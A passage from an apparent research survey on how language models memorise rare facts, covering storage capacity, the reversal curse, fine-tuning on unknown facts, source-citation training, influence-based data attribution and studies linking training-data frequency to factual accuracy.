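| Birth date | 67,200 | 16.04 |
| Birth city | 200 | 7.64 |
| University | 300 | 8.23 |
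| Degree subject | 100 | 6.64 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.04 |
| Total | | 47.59 |

The work city adds nothing, because the employer determines it.

Networks with between 1 million and 500 million weights could store about 2 bits per weight if each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit per weight if it appeared 100 times. At 2 bits per weight, a network with 100 million weights holds 200 million bits. Each person takes up 47.6 bits for their attributes and about 5 more to record which of 160 million possible names is in use, so the network can store about 3.8 million people. With 100 appearances per fact, it can store about 1.9 million.

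By this estimate, a 7-billion-weight model can hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li believe is more than English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites one group's later estimate of about 3.6 bits per weight, and another's calculation that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a very large public database, would take about a trillion weights and 100 passes over the data. So limited capacity may matter for a model expected to know everything in Wikidata, but it doesn't readily explain why a large model gets a fact from Wikipedia wrong.

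Having room for a rare fact also helps a network little if training doesn't use that room. In another experiment, seven-eighths of the training text described 100 million additional people, to stand in for web pages full of facts nobody needs. The network's capacity for the useful facts fell by a factor of 20, even though each was still shown 100 times. Adding a special token to the start of every useful biography reduced the loss to a factor of two. Allen-Zhu and Li compare the token to a web domain such as wikipedia.org, which training text normally omits.

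The results for the 100 million extra people come closest to answering the question about singletons. With 200,000 useful people, the proportions imply that each extra person appeared about 1.4 times on average. The paper gives 0.2, apparently because it leaves out a factor of seven. Allen-Zhu and Li describe what the network could learn about these people as negligible. The ideal learner in the theorem memorises every birthday after seeing it once, but these networks fell far short of that, so real error rates can be well above the theorem's minimum.

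Some engineering choices mainly affect facts that appear less often in training. A type of layer used in Llama and Mistral models made no difference to capacity when each fact appeared 1,000 times, but cut it by a factor of 1.3 when each appeared 100 times. *What the Loss Curve Misses* (2026) tests training with 4-bit numbers, which saves computation, on invented biographies that appear set numbers of times, some of them among ordinary web documents. It finds that the low precision slows the learning of rare facts.

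We cannot infer from these figures how many facts a frontier model stores, or how often a fact must appear in its training data for the model to learn it. Allen-Zhu and Li's networks were tiny by current standards and trained only on biographies that did not contradict each other, with no other skills to learn. Size may also change how efficiently a model learns. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites a 2024 finding that 7-billion-weight models acquire facts much more effectively than 1-billion-weight ones. It is safer to conclude only that the same network stores less about facts that appear less often in its training data.

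### Facts learned in one direction

Varied wording does not help a model recall a fact in reverse if every version puts the parts in the same order. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented statements such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", with 30 paraphrases of each. The model supplied the right name 96.7% of the time when given the description, but the right description only 0.1% of the time when given the name. For other statements that put the name first, accuracy was 50% in the trained direction and zero in reverse, where the model gave the correct name no more probability than a random name from the training set.

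GPT-4 can easily reverse a statement that is in its prompt, so the failure isn't one of logic. Training on text from left to right raises the probability of what comes later given what came earlier, and apparently does little to strengthen the association in the other direction.

Berglund and colleagues also tested for the effect with real facts. When asked about the parents of 1,000 celebrities, GPT-4 could name a parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent's name, it could name the child only 33% of the time, even with ten attempts. This comparison is less controlled because the researchers used GPT-4's own answers about parents to choose the pairs, and GPT-4 may have learned during post-training to withhold information about private individuals. However, Llama-1 base models showed the same asymmetry, though they had no such post-training and their answers were not used to choose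 the pairs.

Later work made the reversal curse look less like a fixed limit of language models. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model with a different training objective, scored about 80% on one reversed task, while Llama scored 0%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and greatly improved their answers to reversed questions. They argue that the problem persists even after training on trillions of tokens because most facts are rare. A rare fact may appear in only one order, whereas a famous one will appear in both. The 2023 figures for GPT-4 do not describe today's frontier models, for which reverse questions are now mainly a test of recall.

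Order could also matter for naming sources. If a document gives its title before a fact, a model asked where the fact came from has to recall the title from the fact, the reverse of their order in the document.

### Confident answers about unknown people

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tracked a network with 44 million weights throughout its training on invented biographies. They tested it on new sentences about the people in those biographies, so that it could not succeed by reciting sentences from its training.

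The network first learned which answers were possible. With 100 possible degree subjects, for example, it would give each a probability of about 1%, for a loss of ln 100, or about 4.6. The loss then stayed near this level for a long time before the network began to learn which subject belonged to which person. This plateau lengthened almost in proportion to the number of people. During the plateau, the network was developing the attention patterns that carry information from a name to the position where the network must predict the answer. When Zucchet and colleagues gave a fresh network the attention patterns of a trained one, the plateau disappeared.

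As soon as the network began to learn about individuals, it also began to give confident wrong answers about people who were not in its training data. It was less confident about them than about familiar people, but still far too confident. A well-calibrated network would have gone back to 1% for each subject.

This goes beyond what the theorem requires. The uninformed model in the theorem's birthday example would usually give a different date if asked again, but an overconfident model may repeat the same wrong date. The experiment probably exaggerates the problem, because its training data gave a full set of facts for every name and included no examples of ignorance, whereas post-training for chat assistants does include them.

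### When frequent facts crowd out rare ones

Some repetition of popular subjects is useful. Zucchet and colleagues found that the plateau was shorter when some people appeared more often than others, because the network could develop its attention patterns on them. After the plateau, the imbalance slowed learning about everyone else. Training on a small group first and then on everyone equally gave better results than either a fixed imbalance or equal frequency throughout.

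Ou, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?*, trained pretrained models, including GPT-2, TinyLlama and Phi-1.5, on facts about invented people. The models learned new facts about subjects they already knew more easily than facts about entirely new ones, and did better on people who appeared up to 27 times than on those who appeared once. The measure was lenient because it counted an answer as correct if its first token was among the model's ten most probable.

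Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026) argue in *PretrainRL* that frequent facts also directly interfere with learning rare ones. Suppose "Brand A shoes are red" appears in the training data 1,000 times as often as "Brand B shoes are blue". A model could ignore the brand and give "red" a probability of 1,000/1,001 for both. It would almost always be wrong about Brand B, but its average loss would be only about 0.008, so correcting the error would barely improve the loss.

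Their remedy is to find the answers a model gives most often to each type of question, then train it to make the right answer more probable and these common answers less probable where they are wrong. For Qwen3-4B, a small Chinese model, this raised accuracy on PopQA from 13.1% to 37.7%, while ordinary training on the same facts raised it to 30.0%. The 7.7-point difference suggests that common wrong answers do keep the model from giving right ones. The larger rise from 13.1% is less informative, because the researchers appear to have trained and tested on the same PopQA questions. They also started from pretrained models, so they did not observe any crowding out as it happened.

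An earlier result from Allen-Zhu and Li is hard to reconcile with this account. When seven-eighths of the training text repeated facts about 1,000 people, the network's capacity for facts about everyone else did not fall. This may be because those 1,000 people had randomly assigned employers and cities, so no single answer became a good guess for everybody. In real data, some answers are more common than others, so a model that has learned nothing about an Italian company can do reasonably well by guessing that it is based in Milan. If this explanation is right, models have the most trouble with a rare fact when its answer differs from the usual one for that type of question.

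### Adding facts after pretraining

The example replies used in post-training may contain facts that the model doesn't know. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested the effect of training on such facts with PaLM 2-S, a Google model. They used real facts from Wikidata because invented ones might have a different effect. They asked the model for each fact with ten different prompts, collected 170 answers, and labelled the fact unknown if none was right. They then fine-tuned the model on training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

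The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When the researchers stopped training early, after five to ten passes, it had learned few of the unknown facts, and they did little harm to its accuracy. After 50 passes, it had learned them all but had become less accurate on facts it could answer before. When every fact in the fine-tuning set was unknown, accuracy on the facts it had originally answered most reliably fell from 95.6% at the early stopping point to 55.8%.

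Across all the sets, a simple formula described test accuracy well:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

Here k is the share of the whole fine-tuning set that consists of known facts the model now answers correctly, and u is the same share for unknown facts. If half of the facts in the set are unknown, learning them all lowers accuracy by 8.3 × 0.5, or about 4.2 percentage points. Measured accuracy fell from 43.0% to 38.8%.

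Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the model learns a habit of giving answers that its knowledge does not support. This would explain why errors also rose on types of question absent from the fine-tuning set. Newer experiments suggest that facts interfere with one another. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) describes teaching a model that "Bergadena", an invented name that sounds like a city, is in Greece. The model then made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. Teaching it that "Loc_fcfb42" is in Greece did not cause such mistakes, even with many new facts of this kind. If a general habit of guessing were the cause, both kinds of name should have led to mistakes.

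It is less clear where the interference occurs. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, gave Qwen2.5-1.5B four types of fact about invented people, then fine-tuned it on questions in which one type was entirely new. Accuracy on familiar facts of that type fell by more than half, and the model paid less attention to the person's name when answering. Including a few familiar facts near the end of training restored much of both. Zucchet and colleagues also found that training on new people erased facts about old ones within a few hundred steps, but attention in their network hardly changed. They attribute the loss to the layers that store the associations. The two groups trained different networks on different tasks, so both mechanisms may be real.

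Post-training is therefore a poor time to teach a model obscure or recent facts. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about continuing pretraining directly on a small specialist collection, and proposes first using the collection to generate varied synthetic text. Developers who don't need to teach new facts can leave them out of the fine-tuning data. Gekhman and colleagues note that Meta matched its fine-tuning examples for Llama 3 to what the model had learned in pretraining. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) compares several ways of doing this, and cites evidence that unknown facts also cause errors in long answers and when they appear in general instruction data, two cases that Gekhman and colleagues had not tested. Developers can also freeze some of the weights or penalise changes in the model's existing outputs.

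Unknown facts can also be used to teach a model to abstain. Gekhman and colleagues replaced the answers to the unknown half of one fine-tuning set with "I don't know". The model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right, and further training no longer reduced this accuracy. Across all the questions, correct answers fell from 43.0% to 36.3%, while wrong answers fell from 57.0% to 22.4%. Because the model withheld some answers it would have got right, the usual scoring, which counts only correct answers, would rank it below the model trained on the original answers.

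## Experiments on tying a model's statements to their training documents

A model trained on biographies of invented people can learn where one of them works but still can't identify which biography the fact came from. This may be because training text has no labels identifying each document, so the model never learns to connect facts with documents. It may also be because a typical statement results from many documents together, with no single source. Some researchers have added labels and trained models to cite them. Others have searched the training data of finished models for the documents behind a particular answer.

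### Adding an identifier to every document

In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024), Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues built a collection of 100,000 short documents about invented people. Each document mixes facts about two to four people, and each fact appears in only one document. Each document's identifier joins the first three letters of those people's surnames, so a document about people named Brown, Goodwin, Austin and Johnston has the identifier bro-goo-aus-joh.

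The researchers trained TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, on all the documents, then fine-tuned it on questions about half of them. When asked where Lora Johnston works, for example, the model should answer "Microsoft Teams" and give the identifier of the document that says so. They tested it with questions about the other half, whose identifiers it had seen only in the first stage. The software restricted the model to identifiers that exist, so the model could cite the wrong document but could not make one up.

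The results depended on where the identifier was placed in each document. When it came at the beginning, the model cited poorly and also answered fewer questions correctly. Khalifa and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to rely on the identifier when recalling the facts, and a question doesn't include one. The reversal curse may also contribute, since the model has to produce an identifier that came before the fact in training.

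Putting the identifier at the end of each document avoids that problem but also failed on the test documents. In training, the model had always seen the whole document before predicting the identifier, whereas a question gives it a single fact. Allen-Zhu and Li's network had a similar difficulty with fixed biographies, where it tied a person's employer to all the facts before it.

Repeating the identifier after every sentence worked much better. The model answered 88.8% of the test questions correctly, and its first choice of document was also correct for 47.3% of those, or about 42% of all the questions. But the repetition added about 80% more training tokens and made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. A method with less overhead kept one identifier at the end and taught the model to answer, then recite the rest of the document until it reached the identifier. This restores the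 context in which the model learned the identifier but makes its replies longer.

Even with an identifier after every sentence, the model needed several versions of each document (three in the main experiments) with the sentences in different orders. When the researchers instead copied each fact into other documents, the model answered more questions correctly but did not cite its sources more accurately. Shuffling the sentences probably helps because the identifier then follows each fact in several contexts, so the model can't rely on one fixed sequence.

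To save computation, training software often packs several documents into one sequence, which lets the model use text from earlier documents when it processes later ones. In early trials, this led the model to associate identifiers with facts from neighbouring documents, so the researchers blocked it from using text from other documents in the sequence.

The letters "joh" in a question about Lora Johnston might reveal part of the document's identifier, but questions about different people with the same surname produced very different lists of likely documents. With random eight-digit identifiers, the model still chose the right document for 39.8% of its correct answers. It had therefore learned real links between facts and documents, though each fact in the collection had exactly one source.

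### Citing real documents by title

Real documents are longer, and their facts often appear elsewhere in different wording. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cite Pretrain*, used about 390 million tokens of Wikipedia pages, web pages from the Common Crawl archive, scientific papers from arXiv, and invented documents that the models had not seen before. They identified each document by its title and had a language model write new titles where these were missing or duplicated. In a preliminary test, a small model trained on papers followed by their titles picked the right title for 53.3% of papers, compared with 2.0% when the identifiers were numbers.

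The simpler of their two methods, passive indexing, puts the title at the end of each stretch of text. Active indexing adds practice material written by a language model. Some of it goes from source to fact, with questions about a named document, such as how the series "Alias Smith and Jones" fits into the career described in the page "Jack Arnold (director)". The rest goes from fact to source. The language model receives related passages from two to four documents and writes a question that draws on several of them, with an answer that gives a title for each claim. The added text came to 2.75 billion tokens, about seven times the original.

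The table shows citation precision, the percentage of citations that were correct, for the 7-billion-weight version of Qwen-2.5. For Wikipedia and Common Crawl, a citation counted as correct if an automatic checker found that the cited document supported the claim. For the other two collections, a citation had to match the document the question was based on.

| Documents | No indexing | Passive indexing | Active indexing | GPT-4.1, no indexing |
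|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 20.0 | 24.1 | 30.9 | 23.0 |
| Common Crawl | 5.9 | 8.9 | 29.3 | 0.0 |
| arXiv papers | 0.6 | 2.4 | 32.6 | 0.0 |
| Invented documents | 0.9 | 2.4 | 24.4 | not tested |

Active indexing improved most over passive indexing on the arXiv papers, by 30.2 percentage points, but two-thirds of the citations there were still wrong. A version with 14 billion weights did somewhat better, scoring 30.8% to 40.9% across the four collections. Repeating the title after each fact had worked on invented biographies but scored only 2.5% on the arXiv papers. Huang and colleagues think it worked on the biographies because those were so uniform.

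The gain on Wikipedia was small partly because the model could cite some pages without indexing. Wikipedia titles usually name the page's subject, so a model can often guess the title without knowing the answer. On another set of trivia questions, a Llama model with a billion weights gave correct citations 59.6% of the time but correct answers 34.7% of the time.

GPT-4.1, a much stronger OpenAI model from 2025, scored 93.0 out of 100 for accuracy on questions about the papers, compared with 66.6 for the actively indexed Qwen model. Yet GPT-4.1's citation precision was zero. This suggests that a model can know a lot about a subject without being able to name the documents that cover it. However, the citation scores are not directly comparable, because the Qwen models chose from a list of valid titles, while GPT-4.1 had to write each title from memory. Its zero on Common Crawl is even weaker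 evidence, since a language model had written some of those titles for the experiment.

Active indexing also gave the model more text to learn from, so Huang and colleagues checked whether quantity alone explained the gain. On the invented documents, extra training passes over the same text with titles did not help. Paraphrasing the facts helped, but less than active indexing, which also gives the model practice in using titles to answer questions. Citation precision was still rising when the added text reached 16 times the length of the original.

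Extra passes helped the model memorise titles. After passive indexing, it identified the title from a complete invented document 27.0% of the time, and more passes raised this to 74.6%. But when it had only a question and its own answer, the extra passes lowered accuracy from 7.8% to 6.0%. With active indexing, it identified the title 95.2% of the time from the complete document and 54.2% of the time from the question and answer. As with the biographies, a model can encode a link and still fail to recall it when asked in a different form.

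The document a model cites isn't necessarily the one it learned the fact from. Qwen had probably learned many of the Wikipedia facts in its original pretraining, from pages that this experiment did not label. Most of the added training text was also practice material about the documents, not the documents themselves. To show that a cited document caused an answer, researchers would have to retrain the model without that document and the practice material based on it.

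### Tracing an answer through the weights

Influence methods work on finished models, and no one needs to have labelled the training data. They estimate how much the loss on an answer would change if one training passage had counted slightly less. The standard estimate of the influence of passage z on answer q is:

influence(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here ∇L(z) is the gradient for the passage, a list of the rates at which the loss on the passage changes with each weight. ∇L(q) is the gradient for the answer. If the two gradients point in similar directions, training on the passage also makes the answer more likely. H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average loss over all the training data curves in each direction. Its inverse reduces the importance of sharply curved directions, because changing the weights in those directions would quickly raise the loss on the rest of the data.

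For a model with billions of weights, H is far too large to compute. TrackStar, the method that Chang and colleagues used to trace the answer about Alemayehu Shumye, approximates H and compresses each gradient to 65,536 numbers. The compressed gradients for 365 million passages still take up 87 terabytes. At the same storage per document, OLMo's 3.2 billion documents would need about 750 terabytes.

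TrackStar also scales every gradient to the same length, so that a passage doesn't score highly just because its gradient is large. In a model with only two weights, an answer might have the gradient (3, 4). A short relevant passage has the gradient (6, 8), which points in the same direction, and a long, less relevant passage has the gradient (100, 0). Multiplying matching entries and adding them up gives the short passage 50 and the long one 300, so the less relevant passage ranks higher. After scaling, the short passage scores 1 and the long one 0.6.

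In the full search, without this scaling or the Hessian, a passage stating the fact appeared in the top ten for only 1.5% of the facts tested. Scaling raised this to 39.3%, and the approximate Hessian to 51.5%. But a standard keyword search, which gives extra weight to rare words and uses no information from the model, reached 84.5%.

Many of TrackStar's highly ranked passages contained related information. For the fact that a poet's native language was Dutch, the top passage gave his birthplace as Amsterdam. For the wrong answer that "Présent" is in English, one passage repeated "Sorry, this entry is only available in", usually followed by a list of languages that included English. For the country of the Munich Symphony Orchestra, the top passage described a recording by the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra. Chang and colleagues suggest that the model learned early in training that Munich is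 in Germany, so passages containing this fact had little effect on it by the end of training.

In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), Yu, Wang and colleagues show how the usual loss causes this problem. If the model gives a token the probability p, then

gradient of −ln p = (1 − p) × gradient of −ln(p/(1 − p))

The negative log-odds on the right keeps a strong gradient even when p is close to 1. With the usual loss on the left, a token with a probability of 0.99 keeps only a hundredth of that gradient. Once a model has learned a fact, it often gives a high probability to the words that state it, so under the usual loss those words hardly count in the passage's score. The extra training step that Chang and colleagues used to test influence should have the same bias, because it also uses the usual loss.

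To test influence methods where the right documents are known, Yu and colleagues taught a 4-billion-weight Qwen model about invented functions, each of which always returns the same value. When one document described each function, TRAK, a widely used method, found about 90% of the right documents. With 50 differently worded documents per function, it found less than 10%. The same change reduced the share found by EK-FAC, another method, from 70% to 45%. Keyword search still worked well, helped by the functions' unique names.

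The researchers corrected much of this by using negative log-odds and by scoring each document by its ten highest-scoring tokens, so that irrelevant words would not dilute the result. In one test with 50 documents per function, the simplest method went from finding 1% of the right documents to finding all of them. Across six methods, the average gains ranged from 35 to 72 percentage points.

Negative log-odds also helped with facts from Wikipedia. Removing the highest-ranked documents and retraining the model lowered accuracy by 8% with TRAK's original ranking and by 40% with the corrected one. Part of the earlier gap between documents that state a fact and documents that influence an answer may therefore come from the methods and not from how models learn.

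Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, start from a model's output and try to trace it back to training samples. They train one copy of the model to be slightly more likely to produce that output and another to be slightly less likely, then look for the samples whose loss changes most. They report better results than earlier methods on measures of influence, but still describe the problem as fundamentally open.

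### Searching for matching text

OLMoTrace, the tool that found ten documents with the clause about the Space Needle, searches the training text directly, without using the model's weights. To search 4.6 trillion tokens quickly, Liu and colleagues sort every position in the text alphabetically by the text that follows it, so the tool can look up a phrase the way a reader finds a word in a dictionary. The tool finds the longest stretches of a reply that occur word for word in the training data and keeps about one for every 20 tokens of the reply, favouring long stretches with unusual words. It then retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch and ranks them by shared keywords. This takes about 4.5 seconds for a typical reply of about 450 tokens.

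Exact matching fails if the model changes the wording. The tool would miss a page that says Seattle put up its famous tower for the fair in 1962, even if the model had learned the fact from that page.

Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, measured a similar failure with computer code. They cut fragments from known files, randomly replaced some of the repeated names, as a programmer might when adapting the code, and searched 100,000 files for the original. A method scored 100% for ranking the right file first, 50% for ranking it second, and so on. On 60-token fragments, OLMoTrace's exact matching averaged 44.3% and the researchers' own method averaged 89.6%, though the tests of their method seem to have included some fragments with no changed names. Their method first looks for generally similar code, then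 compares many small pieces of each candidate with the fragment. A changed name affects only a few of those pieces, but it breaks a long exact match in two. On seven-token fragments, which rarely contain a changed name, exact matching did better, at 26.1% against 10.5%.

Ordinary prose is also hard to trace. Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026), in *DataDignity*, trained nine models on invented encyclopedia pages and looked for the page that supported each answer. They included decoy pages on the same topic with the crucial facts removed. The best existing search method ranked the right page in its top ten 37.3% of the time on average, compared with 52.2% for their new method. Like OLMoTrace, these methods need access to the training documents, which many developers do not publish.

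### Whether a statement has a single origin

Removing documents and retraining the model is the most direct way to find out whether an answer depended on them. In *Under the Influence* (2026), Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues did this with a small model trained on Wikipedia. For each fact the model had learned, such as that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, they removed every sentence they could find that named both parts (Warsaw and Poland). They also removed sentences that named only one part, unless that name was very common. Then they trained a new model on what was left.

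Accuracy fell by only 3.2 percentage points, from 20.5% to 17.3% of 3,221 facts. However, the new model got about 40% of the facts that the original had answered correctly wrong (261 of about 660), so it must also have got roughly 160 right that the original had missed. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute these gains to the multiple-choice format. For example, with fewer mentions of Warsaw in the data, the model was less likely to choose it as the capital of the Czech Republic. Since they trained each model only once, chance may also account for some of the changes.

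The model still got about 400 facts right without their most obvious source sentences, so those sentences were apparently not essential. The filter may have missed other sentences that referred to a person or place differently. The model could also have guessed some answers from related facts or from the sound of a name, since it chose from only about 32 options on average.

The removed sentences do seem to have mattered for the 261 lost facts. Yet when the researchers applied an influence method to these facts, only 19% of the sentences ranked in the top ten named both parts of the fact, while 66% named just one. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The method scales every gradient to the same length to stop long passages from dominating, but this gives a lot of weight to a single name in a very short sentence. The 19% may therefore understate how much the model relied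 on sentences that stated the fact.

These models were very small, and the pattern may change with size. Chang and colleagues found that, as models grew and trained for longer, the most influential passages were more likely to state the fact. But Sindlinger and colleagues cite a study of models with 7 billion and 35 billion weights in which documents supporting the fact were among the 500 most influential in only 30–55% of cases.

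The missing labels explain much of why models can't name a *supporting source*. When Khalifa and Huang and their colleagues added labels and trained models to use them, models with a few billion weights or fewer cited correctly far more often. The results are still poor on real documents, but they show that storing facts in weights doesn't rule out citation. Linking an output to every possible source would take much more than a title. The survey *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026) notes that it would require a thorough tracing mechanism or a map from groups of weights to training samples.

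Even with labels, a common fact would have no single *training origin*. Removing any one document would probably change nothing, as with the ten Space Needle pages. Gurioli and colleagues faced the same problem with code, so they tested only exact copies and copies with changed names. A model may produce more heavily altered code by generalising from many files, in which case the code has no unique source.

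A single origin is most plausible for a fact that appears in only one training document, but models often fail to learn such facts. When a model guesses instead, as it may have done for the city where Alemayehu Shumye died, its answer comes from loosely related passages that need not state it.

When a model invents a fact, its training data may contain no document that supports it. Chang and colleagues traced 1,592 answers marked wrong in their test back to passages in the training data. For 28.5% of these answers, at least one of the ten top-ranked passages supported the answer, often because the answer was correct but missing from the answer key. For the rest, the passages mostly shared a name or part of a name with the question or the answer.

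Training a model to cite doesn't solve this problem if the model can always choose a real title that sounds right. Huang and colleagues' model was asked how Boston was addressing unequal access to communications technology, and answered that the city was providing subsidised smartphones and free digital literacy workshops. It cited "Integrative Technologies in Smart City Infrastructure", a document in the collection that does not support the claim.

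## Studies that count how often a fact or subject appears in training data

Some researchers study existing models and real text rather than invented facts. They count the training documents that mention a fact, then check whether models answer questions about it more accurately when the count is higher.

### Counting documents

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents relevant to quiz questions such as where the poet Dante was born. A document can state the answer in many ways, so they counted every document that mentions both Dante and Florence. They found these documents with an entity linker, a program that matches names in text to entries in a database. The program took about three weeks to process 2.1 terabytes of text on a machine with 128 processor cores.

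BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights, correctly answered 25% of trivia questions when about ten training documents mentioned both the name in the question and the name in the answer, and more than 55% when about 10,000 did.

A document that mentions Dante and Florence may not say that Dante was born there. The researchers read one document for each of 300 questions and found that 33% contained enough information to answer the question, while another 27% contained something relevant. Counting pairs still predicted accuracy better than counting single names. Among questions whose two names appeared together in fewer than five documents, the count for either name alone did not predict accuracy. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) reports a similar pattern inside OLMo. A measure of how regularly the model represents a type of fact correlated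 at 0.82 with pair counts, compared with 0.66 for counts of the subject alone and 0.59 for counts of the object alone.

To test whether the documents cause the correct answers, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion weights on a large collection of web text. They chose 100 questions at each level of document count, deleted every document that mentioned both names, and trained the model again. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many documents and changed little on those with few, which the first model had also answered poorly. The experiment is good evidence that the model's accuracy on common facts depends on these documents, but it doesn't show how many extra documents a rare fact would need. The deletions also removed about 30% of the training data and made the second model slightly worse overall, which may explain part of the fall.

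A count from a public collection may be informative even when a model's training data is secret. Kandpal and colleagues compared five collections and found rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97 between the collections' document counts, so a fact that is rare in one is usually rare in the others.

Some newer studies use faster tools that count exact strings. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) points out that such a count is a minimum, because the tools can miss a copy that differs only by a curly quotation mark or a moved line break.

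### Page views as a stand-in

PopQA, the question set used in the *AFCS* and PretrainRL experiments, measures how popular a subject is by monthly Wikipedia page views instead of document counts. Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) built it for *When Not to Trust Language Models* by turning Wikidata entries into about 14,000 questions of 16 types. The best model they tested, a version of GPT-3, answered about 35% correctly. On the 4,000 questions about the least-viewed subjects, it scored 19%, while models with 20 billion and 6 billion weights scored 16% and 15%. Larger models did better mainly on popular subjects.

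Some of those correct answers were probably guesses. Accuracy was high on questions about a subject's country and hardly depended on the subject's popularity, because a model can often guess the country from the name. It is much harder to guess a film's director from its title, and accuracy on those questions depended heavily on the film's popularity.

### What larger models changed

Kandpal and colleagues were somewhat more optimistic about size, finding that BLOOM's accuracy on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents rose steadily with the logarithm of its number of weights. But the rise was so slow that, if the trend continued, a model would need more than 10¹⁸ weights to match people, over 600,000 times as many as the largest open model that *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* tested in 2026.

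That study tested 201 models on 1,400 questions, grouped into seven tiers of obscurity. Among open models, each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to the average score. GPT-5.5 scored 82.6% overall and 67.4% on the second-rarest tier. On the rarest tier, the leading models reached only about 22–28%, and some of their correct answers were probably lucky guesses. At a given size, open models released in 2026 did no better than those from 2023.

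One of the paper's examples is Hackergame, an annual computer-security contest run by a Chinese university's Linux group. In May 2024, GPT-4o recognized the contest but made up the names of its challenges. By February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could list nineteen real challenges from the 2023 contest.

These scores are not directly comparable with those on PopQA, which has different questions. The tiers also depend partly on which of six reference models could answer each question, so some of the larger models' advantage on obscure tiers comes from how the tiers were defined. The scoring also counts "I don't know" as a failure. Claude Opus's score fell from 73.5% in version 4.6 to 61.9% in version 4.8, probably because the later version declined to answer more often.

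When a prompt leaves open which facts to state, a model may say less about rare subjects. *Beyond Questions* (2026) measured recall, the share of the expected facts that a model produced, and precision, the share of its statements that were right. GPT-5.4's recall rose from 0.24 for the least popular subjects to 0.39 for the most popular, while its precision rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. For DeepSeek V3.2, precision rose as well, from 0.51 to 0.63.

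### References written from memory

Academic papers suit this kind of study because their citation counts are public and anyone can check a reference. In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi (2025) asked GPT-4.1, without web access, for five recent papers on each of 20 computer science topics. Of the 100 references, 15 were entirely correct, 68 matched a real paper but had some details wrong, and 17 were invented. The prompt let the model leave uncertain details blank but required five papers per topic.

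For references to real papers, Niimi scored how similar each was to the correct reference, with 1 as a perfect match. The score had a correlation of 0.75 with the logarithm of the paper's citation count, and the best-fitting line was:

similarity = 0.129 + 0.088 × ln(citations)

Each doubling of citations therefore adds 0.088 × ln 2, or about 0.06.

Niimi also compared references above and below the median of 818 citations, giving 2 points for a correct reference, 1 for a partly correct one and 0 for an invented one. Those above the median averaged 1.245 and those below it 0.725. This comparison is less convincing than the correlation of 0.75, which covers only real papers. An invented paper has no citations, so it presumably always fell in the lower group. Without the 17 invented papers, the lower average would be about 1.09 and most of the difference would disappear.

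The study identifies two thresholds, at about 90 and about 1,200 citations. The first is the midpoint of an S-shaped curve fitted to the similarity scores, where ln(citations) is 2.360/0.523, or about 4.51. The second is the lowest citation count among the nearly perfect references, which is exactly 1,248.

Niimi describes papers above the second threshold as reproduced almost word for word, but several of the study's examples contradict this. For a paper on generative adversarial networks with 19,612 citations, the model got the title, year, volume and page numbers wrong. Niimi thinks it mixed up several well-known papers with similar titles. The model was unlikely to produce a nearly perfect reference for a paper with fewer than about 1,200 citations, but having more citations did not guarantee one.

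Some details became reliable at much lower citation counts than others. The table covers the 68 partly correct references.

| Detail | Correlation with log citations | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Title | 0.60 | Improves steadily from low counts |
| First author | 0.50 | Improves steadily from low counts |
| Co-authors | 0.57 | Rarely right below about 1,000 citations |
| Journal or conference | 0.37 | Rarely right below about 1,000 citations |
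| Pages | 0.31 | Unreliable even at high counts |
| Volume | 0.25 | Unreliable even at high counts |
| Year | 0.04 | No trend |

This order makes sense if the model learns best what people repeat most. Blogs and lecture notes often mention a paper's title and first author, but page numbers rarely appear outside reference lists.

The result for the year is harder to interpret. Niimi suggests that the model guesses when research on the topic was most active, but it may have copied the year from the prompt, which asked for recent papers and included a sample entry dated 2023. The study prints four partly correct references beside the originals, and the model dated all four 2023, although the papers came out between 2020 and 2022. Leaving out the 15 perfect references, which all had the right year, also makes the year look less reliable.

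A model can invent a reference by combining real parts, as in an example from marketing. Niimi asked GPT-4.1 for papers on RFM analysis, which ranks customers by how recently they bought something, how often they buy and how much they spend. The model offered "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making", a 2010 article by Chitturi, Raghunathan and two others in the *Journal of Direct, Data, and Digital Marketing Practice*. No such article exists. The journal is real, apart from an extra comma in its name. The title begins like that of a real 2005 article by Fader, Hardie and Lee, "RFM and CLV: Using iso-value curves for customer base analysis". Chitturi and Raghunathan did co-write a marketing article in 2007, but it was on another subject, and the model gave both of them the wrong initials.

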